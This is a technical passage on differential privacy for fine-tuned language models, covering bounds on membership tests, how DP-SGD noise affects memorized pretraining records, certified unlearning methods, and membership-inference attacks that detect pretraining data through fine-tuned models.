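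$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

The definition also applies to the answer "non-member" with the datasets swapped, which gives a further limit:

$$\text{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\text{FPR}-\delta)$$

Kairouz and colleagues prove that DP is equivalent to both limits holding for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible test. The smaller limit is the binding one. Ignoring δ, it works out as follows.

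| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.165% | 1.65% |
| 1 | 0.272% | 2.72% |
| 3 | 2.01% | 20.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 0.5, a tester who wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand can correctly identify at most about 1.6 members in a thousand, and at ε = 1 about 2.7. More computing power or knowledge of the other records can't raise these limits. At ε = 8, a common setting in language-model research, the guarantee allows nearly perfect tests, so if practical tests do badly there, the cause is the tests or the training rather than the guarantee.

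The limit assumes the same base model whether or not the record was in the fine-tuning data. If the members in an experiment were also in the pretraining data and the non-members were in neither dataset, the test detects traces of both stages and the table doesn't apply. So either this overlap or a software error can cause a measured rate above the limit.

### When the two datasets are correlated

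Overlap is the extreme case of correlation between pretraining and fine-tuning data. In the position paper *When is Differentially Private Finetuning Private?*, Rinberg and Pawelczyk argue that ε and δ alone give little information about privacy when the two datasets are correlated. By design, DP does not account for what an attacker already knows. A model trained on much of the internet contains a great deal of this background knowledge, and users can't easily judge what it can infer about them. They expect a DP guarantee to be most meaningful when the fine-tuning data is unlike anything in the pretraining data. The more similar the two are, the more a model can infer about the fine-tuning data without having trained on it.

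Rinberg and Pawelczyk also expect the problem to grow as models become more capable. Their evidence is earlier tests that prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for email addresses from the Enron Corpus. GPT-4 generally recovered more addresses from the same prompts, and both models did better when the prompt included example addresses. These results don't separate memorization from guessing, because the prompts supplied the email domain and Enron addresses follow an obvious pattern. This matters less for their argument than it would in a study of memorization, because they count any successful inference that the person didn't expect as a privacy attack.

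One proposal is for developers to report, alongside ε and δ, how similar the fine-tuning data is to the pretraining data and how capable the model is, with model size as a rough proxy for capability. The proposal doesn't specify how to measure either. It includes a sketch of an experiment that would fine-tune models of several sizes, all pretrained on the same corpus, at a range of ε values on datasets more or less correlated with that corpus. The experiment would then plot the success of reconstruction attacks against model size.

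Such a report would help a hospital decide how much weight to give ε, but it would be less useful to Tom, because similarity between whole datasets is an average and doesn't show whether a particular person's data is in both. Patient notes may include someone whose details are also on a web page, even if the notes look nothing like web text overall. Chat messages may closely resemble online forums without sharing any records with them. To find people in Tom's position, a developer would have to search the pretraining data for individual records, which few outside developers can do. Neither measure would help Peter, since he isn't in the fine-tuning data.

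### What differential privacy never promised

Defenders of DP usually reply to complaints about correlation that DP never promised to hide facts anyone could learn without a person's record. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may go up as a result, but it would have gone up whether or not that smoker took part, so the study didn't leak the smoker's data.

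The same question arose in a dispute over the 2020 US census. A working paper presented predictions of the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters, based on their surnames and neighbourhoods. The predictions were as accurate with census data released under DP as with the 2010 data, which was interpreted in the paper as a sign that DP might not protect everyone's privacy. Ten researchers replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) that the predictor had learned a relationship between names, places and ethnicity in the population. They wrote that the prediction for a voter could change if the voter moved across the country, because it was never about that voter. They did regard learning the medical details of individual patients in a dataset as a privacy violation.

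Not everyone accepts the distinction this reply makes. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, treat dependence between records as a weakness of DP and propose a variant called dependent differential privacy. Tschantz and colleagues think much of this disagreement comes from confusing causation with association. DP limits causation without assuming anything about how records are related, but it limits association only under extra assumptions, such as independence between records.

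The reply covers whatever a language model could still infer if the person's record had never existed. For example, a model that infers a pregnancy from someone's shopping list has learned the connection from other people's data. The reply also covers an email address that follows the employer's usual pattern and an area code inferred from the name of a town. It doesn't cover the rest of Peter's phone number, because without his web page or another copy of the number, the model could produce those digits only by chance.

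The company could still use the reply if "his record" means only his chat messages, since the model could complete the number without them. Dwork and Roth make a related point about an attack on anonymized film ratings released by Netflix, in which attackers identified subscribers by matching their ratings with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. They argue that under DP, such outside information would help an attacker no more against people in the dataset than against people who were not in it. The fine-tuning guarantee also treats the base model as outside information, but the company ships that model inside its own product, whereas Netflix did not publish the Internet Movie Database.

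The reply works as a defense of the definition of DP and of the company's claim about the chat messages. It doesn't justify calling the finished model private, because by the researchers' own test Peter's number is a detail of one individual in a dataset. Rinberg and Pawelczyk go further and conclude that DP may be the wrong notion of privacy now that datasets hold so much background information. That worry is reasonable for inferences drawn from other people's data. With memorized records, the problem is simply that the developer applied DP to the fine-tuning data but not to the pretraining data.

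### How well the fine-tuning data is protected in practice

Experiments show a large benefit for people in Maria's position. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text. They planted roughly 90 copies of a sentence containing a secret code, which made up 0.25 per cent of the training examples. They then ranked the true code against 1,000 model-generated candidates. Without DP, full fine-tuning and LoRA both gave the maximum exposure. With DP, exposure fell sharply even at ε = 50.

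The formal guarantee can't explain this result, because at ε = 50 it is practically empty. It allows a single example to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, and it is even weaker for the code, which appeared in roughly 90 examples. Clipping and noise evidently disrupt memorization even when there is too little noise for a meaningful guarantee, although a stronger attack might recover more.

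Du and colleagues also ran a membership test on GPT-2 XL, using 10,000 news articles as members and 1,000 others as non-members. Without DP, the test reached an AUC of 0.978 against full fine-tuning and above 0.8 against LoRA. Its AUC was only about 0.6 against prefix tuning and P-tuning, a related method that also trains added input vectors. With DP, the AUC was near 0.58 for all four methods, and lowering ε further made little difference. At ε = 1, the two limits on membership tests allow an AUC of up to e/(1 + e), or about 0.73, so better tests may exist. All of the DP results are for GPT-2 models.

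Models fine-tuned with the same ε can still leak very different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, and Llama-2 on invented author profiles. They checked that the fine-tuning examples were not in the pretraining data, so any leakage came from data that the guarantee covered. They varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusted the noise each time to keep ε and δ the same, and discarded models that performed poorly. They tested Llama-2 by asking which genre each author wrote in. At ε = 8, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter model gave the right genre for more than 80 per cent of the authors, while others got few right.

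The guarantee at ε = 8 is loose enough to allow both results, so they don't contradict the proof. Hu and colleagues had also expanded the profiles fourfold by paraphrasing them, so the same fact appeared in several examples while the guarantee covered only one example. The spread between models was wider for larger models, larger datasets and higher values of ε, and wider for full fine-tuning than for LoRA.

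Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were all associated with more memorization. Developers often adjust these settings to get the best performance at a given ε, and Hu and colleagues found that the gains often came with more leakage. They conclude that ε cannot certify that a model's leakage is acceptable. A regulator may test one model at ε = 8 and find its leakage acceptable, but another model trained at ε = 4 with different settings may leak more.

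## How much fine-tuning noise changes a memorized probability

DP-SGD adds noise to the weight updates during training. The finished model computes its probabilities from the resulting weights, with no further noise. Private fine-tuning is often misread as adding noise to the model's answers, which would blur a memorized phone number. Suppose a system did this by replacing each digit's probability with a mix of 90% the original probability and 10% a random guess. The probability of each digit of Peter W.'s number would drop from 0.98 to 0.892, and that of the full number from 0.82 to about 0.32.

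Developers choose the amount of noise to hide the contribution of any single fine-tuning example, without accounting for what the base model has already memorized. Any damage to the model's memory of Peter's number is a side effect, and we can estimate its size from the training settings.

### From noisy weights to a changed probability

In each step, DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation ησC/B to every trained weight. The noise in one step is independent of the noise in the next, so the variances add up. After T steps the standard deviation per weight is

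$$s=\frac{\eta\,\sigma\,C\sqrt{T}}{B}$$

This assumes that the noise accumulates without correction. Later gradients may correct some of it where it hurts performance on the fine-tuning data. They probably correct little in the directions that Merullo and colleagues linked to memorization, because typical text produces only weak gradients there.

Let δ be the accumulated noise and p the probability of the memorized string. For small δ,

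$$\log p(\theta+\delta)\approx\log p(\theta)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here g and H are the gradient and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of log p with respect to the weights.

The gradient term has mean zero and standard deviation s‖g‖, so it is as likely to raise the probability as to lower it. The number of weights does not appear in the standard deviation. Noise across 125 million weights has a total length of about 11,000 times s, but only its component along g affects the gradient term, and that component is typically about as large as s.

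For a well-fitted string, g is also small, because changing a digit's logits has little effect on its probability once that probability reaches 0.98. The gradient with respect to the ten logits is about 45 times smaller than when all ten digits are equally likely. The gradient with respect to the weights also depends on how strongly the weights influence the logits.

The curvature term has a mean of

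$$\tfrac12\,s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where the trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along each individual weight. It has one entry per trained weight, so it can become large in a big model even if each entry is tiny. It is normally negative for a memorized string, since moving away from well-fitted weights in a random direction tends to make the fit worse. If noise erases a record, it does so mainly through this term.

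### Peter's number after fine-tuning

As an illustration, suppose that η = 0.1, σ = 0.8, C = 1, B = 1,024 and T = 1,000, and that the gradient of log p for Peter's number has length 5. Then s ≈ 0.0025, and the gradient term has a standard deviation of about 0.012. A shift of one standard deviation changes p from 0.82 to 0.81 or 0.83.

For p to fall to 1 in 1,000, log p must drop by ln(820) ≈ 6.7. The curvature term can produce a drop that large only if the trace is about −2.2 million. This figure is a rough scale, not a threshold, because the approximation is meant for small changes and this change is much larger.

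Most of the settings are close to published ones. Yu and colleagues used σ = 0.6, C = 1 and batches of 128 or 256 for GPT-2. For RoBERTa, they used noise multipliers between 0.65 and 0.92 and batches of 2,000. Li and colleagues used batches of 1,024. The learning rate is the exception, because both teams trained with Adam or a close variant rather than plain gradient descent.

Adam divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. In DP training, the gradient it sees is mostly noise. With 125 million weights, σ = 0.8 and batches of 1,024, the noise vector is about nine times as long as the longest possible average of clipped gradients. Dividing by the typical size therefore cancels σ, C and B, and each step moves a weight by roughly η in a random direction. After T steps,

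$$s\approx\eta\sqrt{T}$$

Li and colleagues' default settings use η = 0.001 and 10 passes over about 42,000 restaurant descriptions, or roughly 410 steps. That gives s ≈ 0.02, about eight times the value for plain gradient descent. The curvature term grows with the square of s, so it becomes about 67 times larger.

| | Plain DP-SGD, illustrative | Adam, published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise per weight, s | 0.0025 | 0.020 |
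| p after a one-standard-deviation shift from the gradient term | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.91 |
| Trace needed to bring p to 0.001 | −2.2 million | −33,000 |
| The same, per weight, for 125 million weights | −0.018 | −0.00026 |

With Adam, the outcome depends on the curvature, which neither team measured for a memorized record. A rough estimate includes only the curvature from converting logits into probabilities, and assumes that the weights influence all ten digit logits equally and independently. For a digit at 0.98, this gives a trace of −89 times the squared length of its gradient. If the total gradient has length 5, the trace is between about −220 and −2,200, depending on how closely the gradients of the ten digits align. The curvature term would then lower p by less than 1 per cent under plain DP-SGD, but would lower it to between 0.78 and 0.52 under Adam.

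By this estimate, the noise weakens the memory but does not come close to erasing it, and an attacker could compensate with one or two extra samples. But the estimate omits the curvature of the logits themselves, so a real record could be much more fragile. Testing is necessary to find out what a particular model still reproduces.

### Other reasons a record persists

Many developers never add noise to the base weights because they use LoRA or a similar method. The noise in LoRA's added matrices still affects the output, but through far fewer weights. For GPT-2, rank-4 LoRA trains about 150,000 weights, while full fine-tuning trains 125 million, so the trace has about 1/830 as many entries, although each may be larger. Yu and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as staying on a low-dimensional surface that passes through the base model. Even very noisy LoRA weights cannot move it off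 that surface, so they leave the base model unchanged in most directions.

The company's fine-tuning trains the model only to predict chat messages, whereas methods that deliberately make a model forget often raise the loss on the unwanted text. If the chat messages never show Peter's name followed by something other than his number, no gradient specifically lowers the probability of the number after his name.

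Training on the messages can still lower the memorized probability indirectly. It moves the weights in a fairly consistent direction, and steady movement grows in proportion to T, while noise grows only with √T. Under plain DP-SGD, clipping limits the total length of this movement to ηCT, which is 100 in the example. This limit is well above the total length of the noise, which is about 28 across all 125 million weights. If the movement reached the limit and had an alignment of −0.01 with the direction that raises log p, it would lower log p by 5, which is nearly enough to erase the record.

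Real pulls are shorter because gradients from different messages partly cancel, but their direction matters more than their length. Eichin and colleagues found that other training data worked against the frequent memorized texts in Pythia. A number with many copies in the pretraining data could therefore become less probable if fine-tuning went on long enough. But fine-tuning here lasts only 410 steps, compared with more than 100,000 in Pythia's pretraining.

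### When noise damages the base model

Full fine-tuning adds noise to every weight, yet it can perform about as well as LoRA, which adds noise to far fewer. With well-chosen settings, Li and colleagues obtained almost the same BLEU score at ε = 8 from full fine-tuning of GPT-2 (63.2) as from LoRA (63.4). Yu and colleagues had expected noise in every weight to do more harm, "potentially unlearning the knowledge learned during pre-training". In their own experiments at ε = 6.7, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Base averaged 68.5 per cent over four tasks, against 87.2 per cent for LoRA, but they later attributed the gap to poorly chosen settings and problems with numerical precision. They called it an intriguing theoretical question why the amount of noise made so little difference.

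In image recognition it made a large difference. Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network with about 26 million weights pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 at several noise levels.

| Noise multiplier σ | Last layer only | Full fine-tuning |
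|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 69.9% |
| 0.3 | 61.1% | 53.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 30.9% |

The accuracy of linear probing fell by 21 points when DP was switched on and then hardly changed as the noise increased tenfold, so something other than noise, such as clipping, must have caused most of that drop. Full fine-tuning lost a further 39 points between σ = 0.1 and σ = 1, so noise in the lower layers evidently did serious harm there. Training only the last layer for half of the time and the whole network for the other half worked best at some intermediate noise levels. Ke and colleagues also derived conditions under which linear probing should do better in a two-layer linear network, but they compared upper bounds on the loss, which cannot prove that one method beats the other.

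The formula for s explains much of the contrast with GPT-2. Ke and colleagues used batches of 64, learning rates between 0.025 and 0.1, and 10 passes over 50,000 images, or about 7,800 steps. At σ = 1 and with the same clipping norm as in Peter's example, s would be 14 to 56 times 0.0025. Small batches increase s because, for a fixed number of passes over the data, it is proportional to σ divided by B to the power 1.5. Reducing the batch from 1,024 examples to 64 multiplies s by 64 at the same σ, although smaller batches allow a somewhat smaller σ for the same ε. In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues likewise found that accumulated noise predicted the best batch size better than existing rules of thumb. They also found that larger clipping norms, which add more noise to the weights under plain DP-SGD, performed better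 under strong privacy, contrary to the usual theory.

Low accuracy does not prove that a network has lost its memorized data. Noise may have scrambled its last layer while much of what it learned earlier remains recoverable. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), a study of fine-tuning without differential privacy, traced the distortion of pretrained features to the new last layer, which starts from random weights and needs large updates. Because the layers train together, the features below it change a lot too. Most language models avoid this source of damage, because a model fine-tuned to write text keeps its original last layer and its original task of predicting tokens.

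The same study predicted that fine-tuning would change features more for inputs resembling the fine-tuning data than for other inputs, and its measurements on ResNet-50 matched this prediction. If this carries over to language models, the features for web page text that looks nothing like a chat message should be among those that change least.

### Langevin unlearning

Under some conditions, noisy training provably removes the influence of a record. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, proved this for a procedure called projected noisy gradient descent. Each step is

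$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_R\big(x_t-\eta\nabla f_D(x_t)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\tau\,W_t\big)$$

where x stands for the weights, f_D is the average loss on dataset D, W_t is fresh Gaussian noise and τ sets its strength. The projection Π_R moves the weights back into a ball of radius R if a step takes them outside it. The method has three stages:

1. Train on D with these steps until the probability distribution of the weights settles.
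2. When someone asks for deletion, replace that person's record to obtain a new dataset D′.
3. Run K more steps of the same kind on D′.

To see why this works, imagine two models, one trained with Peter's page and one without it. From now on both take the same kind of noisy step on the same data. Fresh noise gradually blurs the difference between them, and the projection stops them from moving ever further apart. If the initial training was private with a loss of ε₀, then after K further steps

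$$\varepsilon_K\le\exp\!\Big(-\frac1\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}r_k\Big)\,\varepsilon_0$$

α is the order of the Rényi divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions and can be converted into the usual ε and δ. Each rate r_k is above a fixed positive minimum, so the bound shrinks exponentially. If every step reduced ε by 1 per cent, about 460 steps would take it from 100 to 1.

Chien and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum. In one test, they removed 100 images at once from a model trained with weak privacy (ε₀ of about 100). The extra steps still lowered the privacy loss to ε = 1. Across the noise levels they tried, removal took up to roughly 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining.

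An ordinary language model does not meet these conditions.

| Langevin unlearning requires | Ordinary pretraining followed by DP fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Noise during the initial training, so that ε₀ is finite | No noise in pretraining, so ε₀ is infinite |
| Projection of the weights at every step | No projection |
| Gradients over the whole dataset | Gradients over small random batches |
| Further steps on the original data without the record | Further steps on a different dataset |

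The lack of noise in pretraining is the most serious problem, because shrinking an infinite ε₀ by any percentage leaves it infinite. Small batches are another problem. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the result for small batches in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, but only for convex losses, which have no separate valleys. A language model's loss is not convex.

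Although chat messages differ from the pretraining data, training on them could still make models pretrained with and without Peter's page hard to tell apart, provided that his number is not in the messages. It will not reproduce a model pretrained without the page.

The current theorem would guarantee little even for a language model pretrained with noise. For non-convex losses, the guaranteed rate contains a factor that shrinks exponentially with R² divided by the variance of the noise in one step. With the noise from Peter's example and a ball of radius R = 1, which is far too small for a real language model, the exponent is around 800 million. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is too loose for practical use.

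### Guarantees that start from any model

A more recent method, from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), works on a model trained in any way, so the initial training doesn't need noise. It shrinks the model's weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer, then fine-tunes on the remaining data with clipped gradients and added noise. The shrinking keeps any two starting models within 2C₀ of each other, a bound that ordinary pretraining doesn't provide. The proof relies on the clipping and the noise and assumes nothing about the shape of the loss or the content of the remaining data, so it should also apply to fine-tuning on chat messages that don't contain the record.

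The amount of noise is the obstacle. Summed over all T steps, their simplest formula gives a standard deviation per weight of

$$s=\frac{3\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}\,\big(C_0+C_1\gamma T\big)$$

where C₁ is the clipping norm for gradients and γ is the learning rate. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, s is at least 10 times C₀. In a model with 125 million weights and a total length of C₀, a typical weight is about C₀/11,000. The noise would be more than 100,000 times as large as the weights, so nothing useful would remain. At ε = 8 it would still be about 14,000 times as large. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice, but they name the growth of the problem with the number of weights as a limitation.

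Adding weight decay, which shrinks all weights at each step, reduces the noise the method needs but also erodes the original model. Koloskova and colleagues trained an image classifier with 20,000 weights on CIFAR-10 and removed a tenth of its training data. In one run, 30 noisy steps took its accuracy almost to zero, but within about one pass over the data, ordinary fine-tuning made it more accurate than retraining from scratch did. They interpret the quick recovery as a sign that useful information survived, but with the settings they report, weight decay halves the old weights at every step, leaving about a billionth of them after 30 steps.

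They also tested a larger network by freezing a public feature extractor and unlearning only from a small network on top. Their certificate covers the whole model because the frozen part never trained on the data to be removed. Peter's record is in the frozen part, so this reasoning doesn't apply to him.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, found that noisy fine-tuning cut a small image transformer's accuracy from 88 per cent to below 20 per cent, and that 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not repair it. They argue that some such loss is unavoidable, because a certificate that holds for every starting model must also hold for a network with random weights. If noisy fine-tuning of a trained model gives a poor result 1 per cent of the time, then at ε = 1 the same procedure applied to random weights can give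 a poor result at most about 2.7 per cent of the time. The procedure could then train a good model from scratch, and the original training would have contributed almost nothing.

This argument also shows that ordinary DP fine-tuning does not erase its starting point. Li and colleagues got far better scores from pretrained GPT-2 than from random weights, but the scores would have been similar if the noise had made all starting models indistinguishable. This does not show whether a particular phone number survives along with the grammar, but no certificate that covers every base model can apply to such a run.

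A certificate could avoid this conflict by giving a weaker guarantee. Peter needs protection only against a comparison between two similar models, one pretrained with his page and one without it. Dolgova and Stich use this kind of guarantee, replacing C₀ with half the estimated distance between the model trained on all the data and the one trained without the part to be removed. They also add noise to only one block of weights at a time. When they removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, their model reached 83.4 per cent accuracy in under a minute, while retraining reached 86.1 per cent in 46 minutes. The certificate is only as reliable as the distance estimate, which required ten pairs of training runs and would require ten pairs of pretraining runs for a language model.

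Another approach is to measure how much each record affected training. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, replaced the worst-case ε₀ of Langevin unlearning with a separate privacy loss for each record, estimated from the size of its gradients during training. The number of fine-tuning steps needed to remove a record then grows only with the logarithm of its privacy loss. Their measure also predicted which data was hardest to remove when they fine-tuned without noise. The guarantee still requires noise during initial training, and part of the bound doesn't shrink with more fine-tuning.

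Nobody has yet extended a complete certificate of this kind to deep networks. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) provides one for noisy training only in ridge regression, a form of linear regression, and identifies the non-linear training of deep models as the main obstacle. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, treats certified unlearning for large deep models as unsolved.

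## Membership tests on models fine-tuned with differential privacy

The estimates for Peter's phone number suggest that private fine-tuning weakens a memorized record without erasing it. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu et al., 2024) reports the first direct test of whether traces of the pretraining data survive. In its membership tests, an attacker who can query only the fine-tuned model tries to tell whether a particular record was in the pretraining data. All the DP experiments used image classifiers, which are small enough to pretrain more than a hundred times.

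### How the attack works

The attacker tries to determine whether an image came from the pretraining data or from unused data of the same kind. The attacker sends the image to the fine-tuned model and reads the probability it gives to each label. The attacker cannot query the base model, but knows the network's architecture, the training method and what kinds of data the developer used in pretraining and fine-tuning.

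Ordinary membership tests check how confident a model is in an image's correct label, which may no longer exist after fine-tuning. Abascal and colleagues pretrained networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, and fine-tuned them on Caltech 101, which has different classes. One of the pretraining images showed a dugong, a sea mammal with no class in Caltech 101. When tested on the dugong image, models pretrained with it were more confident in "elephant" and "platypus" than models pretrained without it, but confidence in "scissors" hardly differed between the two groups. The image had apparently shaped features that the new animal labels also relied on.

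The attack therefore uses the scores for all the labels together:

1. Pretrain many shadow models, which imitate the target, each on a random half of the pretraining dataset. Fine-tune each on the new task.
2. Choose an image to test. About half of the shadow models had it in their pretraining data.
3. Show every shadow model eight slightly altered versions of the image, such as crops and mirror images, and record the scores for all labels.
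4. Train a small classifier on these scores to distinguish models pretrained with the image from models pretrained without it.
5. Show the image to the target model and run the classifier on its scores.

For each pretraining dataset, Abascal and colleagues trained 129 models. In each of 128 trials, one model was the target and the others were shadow models. Each model trained on randomly selected images, so members and non-members did not differ systematically. The same image was a member for some models and a non-member for others, so the attack could not succeed just by recognizing unusual images.

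### Private training of the last layer

For the DP tests, Abascal and colleagues pretrained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They then replaced the last layer and trained only the new layer on a new task, using DP-SGD at δ = 10⁻⁵. The new tasks included sorting other CIFAR-100 images into 20 broader groups and classifying the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10. The table shows how well the attack identified images from the pretraining data.

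| New task | Fine-tuning | AUC | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | At 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 broad groups | No DP | 0.777 | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| 20 broad groups | ε = 1 | 0.723 | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| 20 broad groups | ε = 0.5 | 0.722 | 3.3% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | No DP | 0.684 | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ε = 1 | 0.658 | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.5 | 0.662 | 2.1% | 6.6% |

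On the first task at ε = 0.5, the attack correctly identified 33 in 1,000 members while wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 non-members, whereas guessing would have identified 1 in 1,000 members. Cutting ε from 1 to 0.5 made almost no difference, because DP fine-tuning added noise only to the last layer and left the frozen layers' outputs for each image unchanged. Abascal and colleagues attribute the small overall drop in the attack's success under DP to the models' lower accuracy on the new task.

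An attacker who could query the base model did better, with an AUC of 0.832 and 15.6 per cent of members identified at the stricter false positive rate. Fine-tuning therefore hid some of the evidence of membership, though most of that effect was present without DP. Abascal and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work in which DP-SGD protected the data under attack. In that work, a leading membership test fell to an AUC of 0.5 even at the much looser ε = 8.

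Showing users fewer scores would not have reduced the leakage much either. In a test without DP, Abascal and colleagues let the attacker see only the score of the most likely label, and the attack's AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.764.

### Training more of the network

The attack became less successful when fine-tuning changed more of the base weights. None of the following experiments used DP.

| Pretraining data and new task | Share of parameters trained | AUC | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
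|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet to Caltech 101 | Last layer only | 0.914 | 20.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet to Caltech 101 | 34% | 0.855 | 11.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet to Caltech 101 | 96% | 0.823 | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Last layer only | 0.684 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 62% | 0.641 | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.624 | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 to pet breeds | 100% | 0.552 | 0.5% |

In the pet task, the model had to distinguish 37 breeds of cat and dog, which had little in common with the CIFAR-100 classes. Frozen features were nearly useless for this task, so Abascal and colleagues trained every layer for 20 passes over the data. The attack then did only slightly better than chance. This experiment changed both the task and the number of trained layers, so it can't show how much each mattered.

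A simpler model isolates the effect of similarity. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average of a small dataset Y with m records, and also has a larger dataset X with n records and a somewhat different average. The developer publishes a mixture of the two sample averages,

$$\hat\mu=\alpha\bar x+(1-\alpha)\bar y$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the larger dataset. X plays the part of the pretraining data. An attacker checks whether the random error in the published average points in the same direction as a particular record's deviation from the average of its population. If every record has d independent coordinates with variance 1, the formula that Abascal and colleagues derive is equivalent to

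$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\sqrt d/n}{\sqrt{2\,(v+\alpha^2/n^2)}}\right),\qquad v=\frac{\alpha^2}{n}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 10,000, n = 1,000 and m = 100, the result depends strongly on the distance between the two true averages. If it is 1, the most accurate estimate uses α = 0.90 and the attack reaches an AUC of 0.98. If it is 10, the best α is 0.48 and the AUC is 0.73. The less useful the pretraining data is for the new task, the less of it the developer keeps and the less the result reveals.

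Abascal and colleagues did not add DP to this model, but adding it can expose the pretraining data more. If noise doubles the variance of the average of Y, the best α in the distant case rises from 0.48 to 0.65, and the AUC rises from 0.73 to about 0.80. Noise makes the private data less informative, so a developer who chooses the best α relies more on the pretraining data. A neural network has no single parameter like α, so this shows only that fine-tuning noise does not necessarily protect the pretraining data.

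Abascal and colleagues never used DP while training all the layers, which is the most important combination to test because it is the only one in which noise would have reached the base weights throughout the network. Their DP results apply best to last-layer training, and to some extent to LoRA and prefix tuning, which also freeze the base weights.

### Images in both datasets

Abascal and colleagues also tested cases like that of Tom, whose phone number is in both datasets. They put about 1,000 images in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data, trained the last layer with DP-SGD on the 20 broad groups, and ran the attack on the shared images.

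| ε | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | Limit for a DP guarantee | Members caught at 1% false positives | Limit for a DP guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.16% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 0.27% | 12.6% | 2.7% |

At the stricter false positive rate, the attack caught about 16 times as many members as the limit allows. This is consistent with the DP theorem, because the limit applies only when the base model is the same with and without the record, but the attack compares models whose base weights differ depending on whether the image was in the pretraining data.

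The earlier results allow a rough check of the DP-SGD guarantee. At ε = 0.5, the attack detected 3.3 per cent of images that were only in the pretraining data. For a fixed test, adding such an image to the fine-tuning data can change this rate by a factor of at most e^0.5, so the rate should be between 2.0 and 5.4 per cent. The measured rate for images in both datasets was 2.5 per cent. At ε = 1, the allowed range is 1.2 to 8.7 per cent, and the measured rate was 4.2 per cent. The check is rough because the two experiments used separately trained attack classifiers.

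The same comparison shows that being in both datasets had no clear effect on whether an image was detected. The attack detected fewer of these images at ε = 0.5 and more at ε = 1. Nearly all of the evidence probably came from pretraining, so a company would be wrong to quote the 0.16 per cent limit as the risk of someone like Tom being identified.

These networks also had far more opportunity to memorize each record than most language models do. The CIFAR-100 networks trained on each of their 25,000 images 100 times, whereas a modern language model trains on much of its text only once.

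### The test on a language model

Abascal and colleagues ran one set of experiments on text, without DP. They used Transformer-XL, a language model with 283 million parameters that its developers had pretrained on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the last third of its parameters to sort short encyclopedia entries from DBpedia into 14 topics. The attacker saw only the topic scores, because the fine-tuned model no longer generated text.

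With 64 shadow models, the attack reached an AUC of 0.673 and identified 3.4 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. When the new task was to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, the AUC fell to about 0.6 and the share of members identified fell to 2.6 per cent. Abascal and colleagues attribute this drop to the same effect of task similarity that they found with images.

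This evidence is much weaker than the image results. Pretraining many language models was too expensive, so every shadow model started from the same public Transformer-XL. The attack couldn't compare models trained with and without a given passage, because no model had been trained without it. It therefore compared passages from WikiText's training split with different passages from its held-out text.

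Any difference between the two groups of passages could look like memorization. WikiText assigns whole articles to each split, so the held-out passages share a limited number of subjects. A model that sorts text by topic is good at detecting such a difference. Abascal and colleagues do not report checking for this problem, for example by running the attack on a similar model that never trained on WikiText, where the AUC should be 0.5.

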